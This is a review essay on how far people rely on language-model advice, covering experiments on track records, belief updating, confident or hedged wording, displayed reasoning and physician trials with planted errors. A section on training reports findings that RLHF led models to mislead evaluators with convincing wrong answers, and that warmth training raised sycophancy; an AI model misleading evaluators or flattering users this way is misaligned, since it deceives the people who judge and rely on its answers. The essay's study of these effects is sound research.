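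The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Its 263 decision-makers were American adults recruited online, and all received feedback. Across the five conversations, they ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with a human adviser 65% of the time. A helpful record raised reliance on GPT-5 in the last conversation from 55% to 90%, but it made no measurable difference to reliance on human advisers.

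The messages themselves are a more likely cause of the difference in reliance than greater trust in machines. The researchers called both kinds of adviser "an advisor" and did not tell participants whether theirs was a human or an AI. Participants who had talked to a human guessed that it was an AI about half the time, and their guess made no measurable difference to their reliance. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the humans'. When arguing for a right answer, GPT-5 made a false statement in about 5% of conversations, while humans did so in 35%. One human told a participant that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Such errors may have made participants less willing to accept the humans' right answers.

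These human advisers were also other participants with no special knowledge, and nearly half the time they had to argue against their own first answer. A hospital pharmacist or a senior partner would be a much stronger alternative to the model.

Participants also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well when the adviser was GPT-5 than when it was human, though the experiment was too small to establish a real difference. In the last conversation, they accepted GPT-5's answer 78% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, a sensitivity of about 0.44. They accepted human advisers' answers 65% of the time when they were right and 33% when they were wrong, a sensitivity of about 0.83. If the difference is real, people recognize a bad argument more easily when it comes from a human than when it comes from a model.

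### High reliance from the start

In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, participants who disagreed with GPT-5 in their first conversation, before it had any track record, switched 83% of the time. After four right answers the rate was 90%, which was not a statistically significant increase. When the adviser was right only half the time, the rate fell to 55%. The researchers had expected people to be wary of the adviser until it proved itself, but they conclude that trust in language models "appears to start high and is lost rather than gained."

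The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second is less secure. The rate started at 83%, so it had little room to rise. The comparison was also uneven, because the model argued for the truth in 80% of the first conversations but only half of the last ones. In an unplanned analysis of conversations in which it argued for the truth equally often, reliance rose from 74% to 90%, though a different version of the analysis gave a weaker result. In the third experiment, on questions that participants felt sure about, 38% followed a helpful adviser without feedback and 67% did with feedback. A good record therefore probably raises reliance when people begin with strong views of their own.

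The hypothesis that demonstrated accuracy drives reliance doesn't explain why participants relied heavily on the model at the start, before they had seen any evidence of its accuracy. They may have brought expectations from other AI tools, or they may have found the arguments persuasive right away. In either case, their later reliance depends on how quickly evidence changes their initially high estimate of the model's accuracy.

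### How fast beliefs change

Bayes' rule gives a standard for how far a belief should move. For a tool's accuracy, one can treat the starting belief as if it came from imagined earlier cases, with *s* successes in *n*. If the user then sees *k* right answers in *m*, the rule gives:

updated belief = (*s* + *k*) ÷ (*n* + *m*)

Suppose an accountant believes a model is right 80% of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if she had seen it get 8 of 10 answers right. She then checks ten more answers and finds five right. By Bayes' rule, her estimate should fall to 13 of 20, or 65%. If it falls only half as far, to 72.5%, she is underreacting to the evidence, which psychologists call conservatism.

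Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured the rate in an experiment with 240 American adults. Each participant did ten rounds of three tasks with what appeared to be one AI assistant. Its answers were scripted to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on planning a day's travel and 90% on questions about pictures. In each round, participants chose whether to answer or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer and the AI's, and then estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

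To work out how many imagined cases each starting belief was worth, the researchers asked participants in advance what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one. Someone at 80% who would go to about 82% or 73% treats the belief as worth ten cases, like the accountant. In the main analysis, beliefs moved 0.52 points for every point that Bayes' rule called for. That analysis left out many participants' answers because their replies to the hypothetical questions were inconsistent, but versions with looser criteria gave 0.47 to 0.49. Since the standard came from participants' own forecasts, their beliefs moved less than they had said they would.

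If the accountant kept updating at half the Bayesian rate, her estimate of the model's accuracy would improve only slowly. After 40 answers, 20 of them right, the Bayesian estimate is 56%, and hers would still be 68%. Her slow learning harms her only when it changes whether she checks an answer. If a check takes 18 minutes and a missed error wastes 60, checking saves time on average once the chance of error exceeds 30%. After her first ten answers, the Bayesian estimate of that chance is 35%, so she should check, but her own estimate is 27.5%, so she doesn't. If a check took 5 minutes, she would check on either estimate.

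Participants' beliefs did affect their reliance. Those who estimated the AI's accuracy 10 points higher had about 20% higher odds of delegating the next question to it, and those with more confidence in themselves delegated less. Participants delegated least on grammar, where the AI was least accurate. This may be because reliance tracked accuracy across tasks, or because people were more willing to judge a sentence for themselves. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the AI's scripted grammar answers were right 30% of the time for every participant.

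Biswas and colleagues claim that participants' beliefs about the AI carry over from one task to the next. A participant who finished one task with a belief 10 points higher started the next about 3 points higher, although the AI's accuracy on the two tasks was unrelated. Part of this may be temperament, because people who are optimistic about AI will rate it highly on every task. When the researchers compared participants only with themselves, the carryover shrank to 0.4 points for every 10 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. That comparison used only two transitions per person, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

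A third estimate avoids the problem of temperament, because the order of the tasks was random. When participants had just seen accuracy 10 points higher, their starting belief about the model's accuracy on the next task was about 0.9 points higher. On that estimate, having just done the picture questions instead of the grammar task would raise the starting belief by about 5 points. Experience with one task seems to affect expectations of another, but only slightly. Some carryover may be sensible outside the laboratory, since a model that is strong at one kind of work is often strong at related kinds.

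Immediate feedback can teach people when to trust a tool, as well as how accurate it is on average. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants saw only how confident an AI claimed to be, guessed whether its answer was right and then learned whether they had guessed correctly. They got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, even in a condition where higher stated confidence meant lower accuracy. This suggests that people can learn to interpret a misleading signal in reverse, provided it misleads consistently and they learn the result each time.

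### Longer experience and the problem of familiarity

Hour-long experiments cannot show what happens over months of use. In *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran six studies of three sessions each. Participants estimated companies' creditworthiness, saw the AI's estimate and could then revise their own. The AI was a purpose-built statistical system, not a language model, and was more accurate than the participants.

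Over the sessions, people's first estimates moved closer to the AI's. *The Confidence Equation*, a Journal of Management Studies summary by the researchers, reports that accuracy and relative dependence on the AI both rose, but participants continued to lean towards their own first estimates. Those who moved further towards the AI's estimates made smaller errors, so participants relied on the AI too little, even with feedback. A replication with full-time employees gave broadly similar results.

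Lee, Woo and colleagues described two experiments of this kind in 2022, in *When Can AI Reduce Individuals’ Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?*, with 122 and 135 business students in South Korea. Each student rated 30 companies over about two months and saw only a total performance score after each session of ten companies. The students agreed to revise their estimates in only a third of cases, although some of the refusals must have come when their estimate was already close to the AI's. With experience, the gap between the students' first estimates and the AI's advice narrowed in the experiment without last year's credit score but widened in the one that supplied it.

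Jones and colleagues' participants may have given way more readily than the credit-rating AI's users because the advice took a different form. The credit-rating AI supplied a number, much like a bare hint, and its users had already worked through the company's figures.

These studies cannot separate the effect of the AI's accuracy from the effect of familiarity. No group worked with a less accurate AI, so practice at rating companies, familiarity with the AI and evidence of its accuracy all increased together. Even the movement in first estimates is ambiguous, because people made those estimates before seeing the advice, and anyone who gets better at rating companies will come closer to an accurate AI's ratings without relying on it.

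The same problem affects *Authorship Drift* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026), which asked 302 native English speakers to write an argumentative essay in 30 minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Before each new request, participants rated how much they trusted the model to support them. Trust rose by an average of 0.11 points per turn on a 7-point scale, or roughly half a point over a typical session of four or five turns. Participants' confidence in their ability to write the essay alone fell by about the same amount per turn.

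For most participants the change in trust was small. Park and colleagues classed 76.5% as stable and 15.6% as increasing, and the increases came mainly from people who had started low. This is partly a result of the scoring, because an increase meant a gain of at least 2 points, which was impossible for anyone who started at 6 or 7. The researchers did not vary or measure the quality of the model's help, so trust may have risen because participants read its suggestions and rightly found them good, or because they grew used to it.

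### How far the results carry to work

Nearly all of the participants in these experiments were students or online workers, and most had little at stake. Jones and colleagues paid nothing for right answers, while Biswas and colleagues offered a bonus of up to £3. A doctor choosing a dose has more reason to think hard and more relevant knowledge. Yet in Jones and colleagues' first three experiments, people who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no better at resisting persuasion about it, although people who enjoyed effortful thinking were better at resisting. Only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced", however, so this is weak evidence about real specialists. The finding that a model's track record makes no difference without feedback comes from an even narrower sample, made up entirely of students at one American university.

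The advice was also artificial. Jones and colleagues' model argued for falsehoods when instructed to, and in the last conversation it always disagreed with the participant. A deployed model is usually meant to answer correctly, and its mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than deliberate arguments for a wrong answer. Biswas and colleagues' scripted assistant had a fixed accuracy for each task, but a real model's accuracy varies with the question and how the user phrases it. Both papers are better evidence about how people learn from a model's track record than about how often professionals accept errors.

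The track records were also unusually easy to tell apart. Anyone who learns the correct answers can distinguish an adviser that is always right from one that is always wrong after four questions. Professionals face smaller differences in accuracy. A tool that is 95% accurate gets four answers in a row right 81% of the time, and one that is 85% accurate does so 52% of the time, so four correct answers hardly distinguish them. The less accurate tool makes three times as many errors, but a user may need to check dozens of answers to notice.

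People in many jobs don't get those checked answers. Biswas and colleagues point out that programmers, people cleaning data and people filling in forms often find out quickly whether the AI was right, although a program that runs may still compute the wrong thing. By contrast, Jones and colleagues note that it may take years to find out whether financial advice was good, that a business decision can fail for reasons unrelated to the advice, and that some questions never get a settled answer. Their experiments compared authoritative feedback after every question with no feedback, and most professional work falls somewhere in between.

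Partial feedback can mislead users about a tool's accuracy. Suppose a lawyer uses a tool that is 85% accurate for 100 pieces of research and discovers only 3 of its 15 errors. If she counts the rest as successes, the tool appears to be 97% accurate. If her initial belief was equivalent to having seen 8 successes in 10 uses, updating by Bayes' rule would raise her estimate from 80% to about 95%, well above the true 85%. If she updated half as much, her estimate would be about 88%, which is closer only because she learned less from a misleading record.

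## Experiments that vary wording, length and tone

Jones and colleagues compared conversations to bare hints, so several features of the advice changed at once. Other researchers have kept the model's answer fixed and changed only its presentation. If the style hypothesis is right, a more confident or polished reply should make people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, without changing their sensitivity.

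### Confident and hedged wording

Steyvers and colleagues recruited 301 American adults online and gave each 40 questions with a model's answers. Some participants saw multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of academic and professional knowledge, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. Participants in both groups estimated the chance that each answer was right.

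The first 122 participants read the models' explanations unaltered and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their ratings had an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, while the models' internal confidence, which participants did not see, had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. For the other 179 participants, the researchers prompted the models to sound sure, somewhat sure or not sure, at three lengths. The shortest replies were about nine words long, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

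Each step up in expressed certainty raised participants' confidence in the answer, whichever model had produced it. The Bayes factors were above 100, meaning that the data were over 100 times more likely if wording mattered than if it didn't. It is reasonable for readers who cannot judge an answer to doubt it when its source expresses doubt. In the longer replies, however, the content changed along with the tone. When prompted to sound unsure about two carts that stick together in a collision, GPT-3.5 falsely added that the carts might not move in the same direction. Some readers may have reacted to this error and not to the hedging.

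The experiment provides less evidence about reliance. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer after reading the model's, and the two answers matched 82% of the time across all styles. When the answers differed, participants were right 33% of the time and the model 39%, so participants would have done slightly better by always choosing the model's answer.

In *Rel-A.I.*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured whether people chose to rely on an AI agent. Participants played a trivia game in which they saw a question and only the opening words of the agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...". They could either rely on the agent or say that they would look the answer up later. Relying on it gained points if it was right and lost points if it was wrong, while looking the answer up scored nothing. In one experiment, 50 people relied on the agent 95% of the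 time when it expressed certainty, about half the time when it used moderate expressions such as "I'm pretty sure it's...", and 10% of the time when it expressed doubt.

The gap is so large partly because participants had almost no other information to use. The game also can't show whether confident wording increases reliance on wrong answers as much as on right ones, because participants never saw an answer. Points did not affect participants' pay, so a bad decision had no consequences for them outside the game.

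In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) ran a similar game with 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese. Participants relied on strongly worded replies 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. The Japanese speakers also relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English. Hedges are more common in ordinary Japanese, so readers may take them as politeness. Translating an assistant's cautious phrases word for word can therefore weaken the caution.

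A reply can sound certain without using words that express certainty. According to Rathi and colleagues, earlier work found that people rely on plain statements ("The answer is...") even more than on emphatic ones, and that models rarely express uncertainty unless asked.

Hedging is also associated with more scrutiny outside the laboratory. In the real conversations that Biswas and Lin analysed, users were more likely both to question and to dispute replies that contained hedges, and the association was slightly stronger for questioning. These conversations can't isolate the effect of wording, because a model may hedge most on questions where users would have doubted the answer anyway.

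### The same phrase in different contexts

In one of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, each participant played with two agents. One mixed expressions of certainty with moderate ones, and the other mixed moderate expressions with doubtful ones. Participants relied on the moderate expressions about 5 percentage points more often when they came from the less confident agent. The researchers find this worrying, because a developer could match each phrase to the right probability and users might still rely on it to different degrees. But this may be a sensible way to read the phrase, since "I'm pretty sure" suggests unusual doubt when it comes from an agent that usually claims to be certain.

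The statistical support for this difference is weaker than it looks. The published test has 1,998 degrees of freedom, although only 50 people took part. It appears to treat 1,000 random redraws of the data for each agent as independent observations, and with enough redraws almost any difference would be statistically significant.

Participants' opinions of the two agents differed much more. They rated the doubtful agent's competence at 2.5 out of 5 and the confident agent's at 3.4, and 40% would have worked with the doubtful agent again, compared with 74% for the confident one. Since the answers were hidden, participants had no evidence from the game that the confident agent knew more. A company that makes its model more candid about uncertainty may lose users to a rival whose model sounds more confident.

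Reliance also varied by subject. Another 50 participants relied on expressions of certainty 90% of the time in mathematics and 83% in law, and on moderate expressions 59% of the time in mathematics and 50% in law. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because people still think of computers as calculators. Relying more on the model in mathematics could be an example of the functional specificity Lee and See described, but only if the model is better at mathematics than at law, which the game did not test.

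### Length

In Steyvers and colleagues' study, the long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. Participants were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. The Bayes factor was 25 for long versus short explanations and over 100 for short versus none.

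The extra words did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the data were about four times as likely if length made no difference to this ability as if it did. Longer explanations therefore seem to have raised confidence in wrong answers about as much as in right ones. This is the clearest case of an effect the style hypothesis predicts, although it concerns people's beliefs and not what they did with the answers.

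A longer explanation also gives a reader more to check. A tax lawyer, for example, may notice a misquoted statute that a short answer would have left out. The participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study mostly lacked the knowledge to catch such errors. Those who rated their knowledge of a topic above 50% were not measurably better at judging the answers than the others, but self-ratings are a poor measure of training.

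### Displayed reasoning

Many current models show users step-by-step reasoning before the answer. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether the tone of this reasoning affects how carefully people read it. Each of 800 online workers saw one case, which consisted of a picture, a short description of a social situation, and an AI's reasoning about whether the conduct was morally acceptable. The reasoning was either sound or contained one planted flaw (a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail). They varied the tone by swapping words, using "might" and "perhaps" in the hedged version and "definitely" and "it is evident that" in the confident one. The versions were almost the same length.

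Participants reported whether the reasoning contained an error. They also used 7-point scales to rate their agreement with the verdict and their willingness to trust the system with similar judgements.

| Tone of the reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement with the verdict | Trust in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

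Confident wording reduced error reports by 10 percentage points compared with hedged wording, but it had no measurable effect on agreement or trust. Park, Deng and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. They describe the error-report rates for each tone as averages over the three kinds of flaw, but participants reported errors in 39%, 69% and 66% of those cases, which average 58%. The rates for each tone are too low to fit that average, so they probably include the cases with sound reasoning, where any reported error was a false alarm. Confident wording may have made people less willing to report errors in general, without making them worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning.

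The verdict had a much larger effect than the tone. When the reasoning was sound, participants' average agreement was 5.9 if the verdict matched the human annotators' and 2.5 if it didn't. People have their own views on moral questions, and a few emphatic adverbs did little to change how much they agreed. The paper does not report the effect of tone separately for right and wrong verdicts, so we can't tell whether a confident tone helped wrong verdicts more. Participants also didn't have to act on a verdict, so their agreement is closer to an opinion than to reliance.

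*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared showing people several kinds of reasoning with showing them only the answer. Participants had finished secondary school and judged answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that were too hard for most of them to solve. Each person saw eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. One group saw only the answers. Other groups also saw the model's full reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), a summary of the trace, or an argument for the answer that a second model wrote afterwards. The last column of the table gives the sensitivity implied by the two acceptance rates.

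| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 0.16 |
| Answer and full trace | 75% | 54% | 0.57 |
| Answer and summary of trace | 66% | 51% | 0.39 |
| Answer and argument for it | 74% | 58% | 0.44 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and after-the-fact arguments raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right, but their figures support a weaker claim. The full trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument raised both, by 14 points for right answers and 4 for wrong ones. With 25 people in each group, a difference of 4 points could easily be chance, and even the 15-point rise is uncertain. The experiment gives little support to the claim that wrong answers gain as much acceptance as right ones, though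 it also does not show that displayed reasoning improves judgement.

Participants were poor judges of what helped them. They called the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time and the full trace 57% of the time, although they accepted wrong answers most often when shown the argument. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

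### Warmth and flattery

Zhou and colleagues tested warmth by adding a greeting, such as "I'm happy to help!", to half of one agent's replies. Ratings of the agent's warmth rose by 33% and ratings of its competence by 8%, while reliance rose by less than 2%. The paper's abstract reports that people rely 30% more on models they see as more competent, but that figure comes from grouping participants by how competent they thought the agent that used greetings was. It does not measure the greeting's effect, because people who like an agent for any reason may both rate it highly and rely on it.

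A few friendly words thus seem to add little to reliance. Warmth may do more harm by making the answers worse. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that such training lowers reliability and increases sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The researchers asked for warmer replies that reassured users and validated their feelings but kept every fact the same, so they did not ask for less reliable answers. If friendlier models are less accurate, users who rely more on friendly models will tend to rely more on the less accurate ones.

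Flattery can also weaken a check that professionals use without thinking about it, which is whether the model agrees with them. The three tax advisers described earlier could take agreement as a good sign, because when the model gave the same answer as they did, it was wrong only 15% of the time. That worked because the model answered without knowing their view. Suppose an adviser types, "I think this expense is deductible, do you agree?" and the model always does. They would then agree on all 100 questions and both be wrong on 35. The adviser would be more confident but know no more about which answers were right. Asking the question neutrally, before stating a view, avoids this particular problem.

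### How training can produce persuasive errors

Developers commonly adjust a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The method rewards whatever raters prefer, so a convincing answer that they cannot tell is wrong earns the same reward as a correct one.

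Training can make a model's errors harder to spot in two ways. Suppose a model gets 30 answers in 100 wrong, and that 15 of the errors are obvious and 15 convincing. If training corrects the obvious errors, only the 15 convincing ones remain. Users will find the model's mistakes harder to spot, but they will accept no more wrong answers than before. If training instead makes the obvious errors convincing, the model still gets 30 answers wrong, and users may accept all 30.

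Wen and colleagues demonstrated the second, more harmful effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). After training on human feedback, their models were no better at reading-comprehension and programming tasks, but the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on reading comprehension and 18 on programming. The models were small by current standards. The evaluators had only a few minutes per answer, and many professionals also work under time pressure.

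Raters' preference for confident answers probably contributes. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites evidence that raters often prefer confident answers whether or not they are correct, and that the models trained to predict raters' choices tend to favour certainty over accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues point to people's preference for long, detailed explanations, and they also suggest a cause unrelated to raters. A language model writes one word after another, so once it has given an answer, the most likely continuation is text that supports that answer. If they are right, changing how raters judge answers would not entirely solve the problem.

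A later study by Park, Deng and colleagues examined how six newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, expressed themselves when reasoning about moral cases. Words of certainty appeared in roughly 35% to 50% of replies and hedges in 24% to 48%, though some prompts asked the models to state how certain they were. The most common flaw in the reasoning was a missing step, which was also the flaw human readers most often overlooked. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarises other work that found that models hedged rarely and inconsistently. In one study it cites, models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious, even though users might need those explanations most in such cases.

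These measurements show that newer models still often sound more confident than they should. They do not show how much of that overconfidence comes from training on human feedback, because that requires comparing the same model before and after that training, as Wen and colleagues did. Jones and colleagues' results with GPT-5 do not show this either, because the model was instructed to argue for wrong answers.

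### When style is a valid cue

In most of these experiments, the researchers assigned style without regard to whether the answer was right. This is a good way to measure the effect of style, but it also means that anyone who uses style as a clue to accuracy will do badly. Outside the laboratory, hedged answers may be weaker. A reader who has learned to trust them less will look gullible in the experiment, though the habit may serve her well at work.

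Whether confident wording signals a more accurate answer depends on the model. Rathi and colleagues prompted three models from 2024 to express some degree of certainty with each MMLU answer. In English, GPT-4o was wrong on about 19% of all questions but only 11% of those it answered with strong certainty. The larger of two Llama models from Meta was wrong on 33% of all questions and 36% of those it answered with strong certainty, so its confident answers were no more likely to be right.

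GPT-4o's wording would have helped a professional decide which answers to check. It used strong expressions in 42% of its English replies, which implies that roughly 25% of the rest were wrong. If a check takes 10 minutes and always finds the error, and a missed error wastes 60 minutes, then accepting 100 answers unchecked would waste about 1,140 minutes and checking them all would take 1,000. Checking only the answers without strong wording would take 580 minutes, and missed errors in the others would waste about 280 more, for a total of about 860. The same rule would have saved no time with the Llama model.

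Rathi and colleagues multiply the rate of reliance on strong wording by the rate at which strongly worded answers are wrong, and call the result "overreliance risk". For GPT-4o in English, it is 66% × 11%, or about 7%. But participants also declined to rely on a third of the strongly worded replies, even though GPT-4o was right 89% of the time when it used such wording. If looking up an answer takes effort and a mistake does little harm, much of that refusal is underreliance. The calculation is only a rough guide, because the participants answered hard geography questions and the error rates come from MMLU.

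Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of matching a model's wording to its confidence. Different participants had seen the same question in different tones, so the researchers could afterwards select only the ratings where unsure wording went with low model confidence and sure wording with high. In this selection, participants' confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and they separated right answers from wrong ones better than those who had read the unaltered explanations. However, no participant used a model whose wording always matched its confidence, so the experiment can't show whether people would learn to trust such a model's hedges.

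Participants' own answers to the questions did not improve. They were better able to tell when the model was likely to be wrong, but they did not know enough to replace its answer. Professionals often have another way to find the answer, such as reading the statute or calling a colleague, so a well-placed hedge is more useful to them.

Readers may pick up subtler cues too. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, the published rates imply that about 56% of answers were wrong when participants found the trace unhelpful, compared with 45% when they found it helpful. The cue is weak, and participants rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so their judgement may have influenced the rating.

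### Professionals in their own field

Nearly all of this evidence comes from online workers. Specialists might be less swayed by polished writing because they can judge its content. Palod and colleagues found some sign of this. Among participants who saw only the answer, those who said they already knew the solution judged the answer correctly 80% of the time, compared with 47% for those who could not solve the problem. However, few participants said they knew the solutions, and a school-level physics problem is unlike a diagnosis.

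Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, tested specialists on material from their own field. They showed 69 readers with machine-learning expertise, most with or near a doctorate, summaries of machine-learning papers in three versions: the original, the original edited by a small Llama model, and a summary written by the same model. The readers could not reliably tell who had written what. They rated the edited versions best for clarity, conciseness and trustworthiness, and the model's own summaries worst.

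Editing the summaries therefore improved specialists' opinion of writing in their own field. The trust questions included whether they trusted the research itself, which editing the summary could not have improved. But fluency alone was not enough, since the same model wrote the summaries that readers liked least. Akpinar and colleagues measured ratings, not reliance, and the editing may have changed content as well as style.

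In Chen, Meng and colleagues' *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), seven endocrinologists scored four AI systems' answers to questions from people with type 2 diabetes. The systems did well on facts and lifestyle advice but worse on reasoning about medication. Chen and colleagues use the term "fluency illusion" for polished language that suggests more authority than the clinical content deserves. The specialists evidently found faults despite the polished language, at least when grading against a rubric, but a doctor with a patient waiting may read less carefully. The study didn't compare the answers with plainly written versions, so it can't show how much the polish affected the scores.

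Neither study of specialists gave participants a record of the model's accuracy to weigh against its style. A direct test of whether demonstrated accuracy or style drives reliance would provide one. Some professionals would work with a model that is right 90% of the time but hedges, others would work with one that is right 60% of the time but sounds certain, and all of them would learn the correct answers as they went. The first group should end up relying on its model more if demonstrated accuracy drives reliance, and the second group should if style does. Adding groups with an accurate, confident model and an inaccurate, hedging one would show the effect of each factor with the other held constant.

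Two experiments with non-specialists come close. Jones and colleagues compared hints with conversations and also varied the adviser's record. In *Learning to Trust*, participants learned to reverse a misleading confidence signal. However, Zhou and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which an overconfident system distorted people's later decisions about whether to rely on it, even after its stated confidence matched its accuracy. People can learn how a model's confidence relates to its accuracy, but they may be slow to notice when that relationship changes.

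## Trials in which professionals receive right and wrong advice

Several trials have given physicians and management consultants a language model's advice on cases like those they handle at work. In some trials, the researchers made sure that part of the advice was wrong. In others, the model usually did better than the professionals, so the results can show how much of its help they used.

### Planted errors in medical advice

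*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial in which some physicians received model advice with planted errors. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had each completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with their usual reference material. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into its recommendations for three of the six cases. Three other physicians, who did not know which advice each participant had received, graded the diagnoses, the evidence cited for and against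 them, and the proposed next steps.

Physicians with clean advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with clean advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for practising doctors, only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted the model.

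These averages understate the effect of an error on the case that contained it, because the flawed group received errors in only three of its six cases. If those physicians did as well as the others on the three clean cases, the whole 14-point loss came from the cases with errors and averaged about 28 points on each. On the same assumption, they still put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases with errors, so they usually did not adopt the model's mistake. The assumption may be wrong, because physicians who caught an error may have begun to distrust the good advice too. Part of the loss would then be underreliance.

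It is also unclear how much of the loss is overreliance, because no group worked without the model. Suppose physicians alone would have put the right diagnosis first 75% of the time on the three altered cases, and that clean advice raises this to 90% while flawed advice lowers it to 62%. Of the 28-point difference, 15 points would be help that the group with flawed advice never received, and 13 would be harm from accepting a wrong answer. The missing help could be large. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 physicians who had also had AI training, those with a model scored 71.4% and those without scored 42.6%.

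The error rate of three in six is far higher than a hospital would tolerate in a tool it had chosen. If each error lowers the score by 28 points, a model that errs in half of the cases lowers the average by 14 points, and one that errs in a twentieth lowers it by 1.4. But the loss per error probably depends on how often errors occur. Physicians who often see bad advice have reason to check the rest, but they may stop checking after a hundred good answers, so each error by a more accurate model could do more harm. A trial with a single error rate can't show how the loss per error changes with the error rate.

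The trial also cannot show whether the training worked, because every participant had received it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the training did not prevent the loss in this group, but that the trial does not measure the effect of training or show that training is useless. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points or many more. A 2026 follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used the newer ChatGPT-5.1 and 72 physicians, again with errors in three of six cases. All of its participants had AI training and both of its groups received the flawed advice, so it cannot answer these questions either.

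### Good advice left unused

An earlier trial appears to show the opposite failure. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All could use their normal reference sources, and a random half could also use GPT-4. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so the model could not have learned the answers in training.

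Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points, with an interval from −4 to 8, so a modest benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on the same cases, and after adjustment it scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

On these figures, a physician who had copied out the model's answers would have scored higher than nearly all of her colleagues. The trial doesn't establish that the physicians saw the right answers and rejected them. The researchers had refined the prompt for the model-only runs over several rounds and included the full case every time. The physicians wrote their own prompts, and eight of the 50 had never used a language model before. Some may have scored lower because they received worse answers, not because they relied too little on right ones. The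 scoring may also have favoured the model. Graders gave no points for anything left blank, which penalises a physician with limited time more than a program that fills in every box. Sánchez notes that the researchers' proposed explanations, including poor prompting and the dismissal of suggestions that contradicted a first impression, remain untested.

### Whether the gap has closed

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested 70 other physicians a year after Goh and colleagues, using the same six cases and scoring. They replaced the ordinary chatbot with a version of GPT-4 that followed a set routine. The physician pasted in the whole case, which removed most of the prompting problem. The model gave its own diagnoses, then compared them in writing with the physician's, listing agreements and disagreements and criticising each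 diagnosis.

Physicians who saw the model's analysis before giving their own scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the model's analysis and 82% after. The model alone averaged 87%, which was not statistically distinguishable from the scores of physicians who used it. The gap between the model and physicians who used it was therefore 2 to 5 points, down from about 16.

The model's median score was 89.5%, no better than the 92% in the earlier trial, so the improvement must have come from how the physicians used it. Everett and colleagues credit the design of their system. That is plausible, but the physicians in the second trial were also more used to language models, with 39% using them at least weekly, compared with 16% in the first. Since no group in the second trial used the ordinary chatbot, the effect of the design can't be separated from the effect of a year's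 familiarity. Part of the rise from 75% to 82% may also have come from taking a second look at the case, which can help even without a model.

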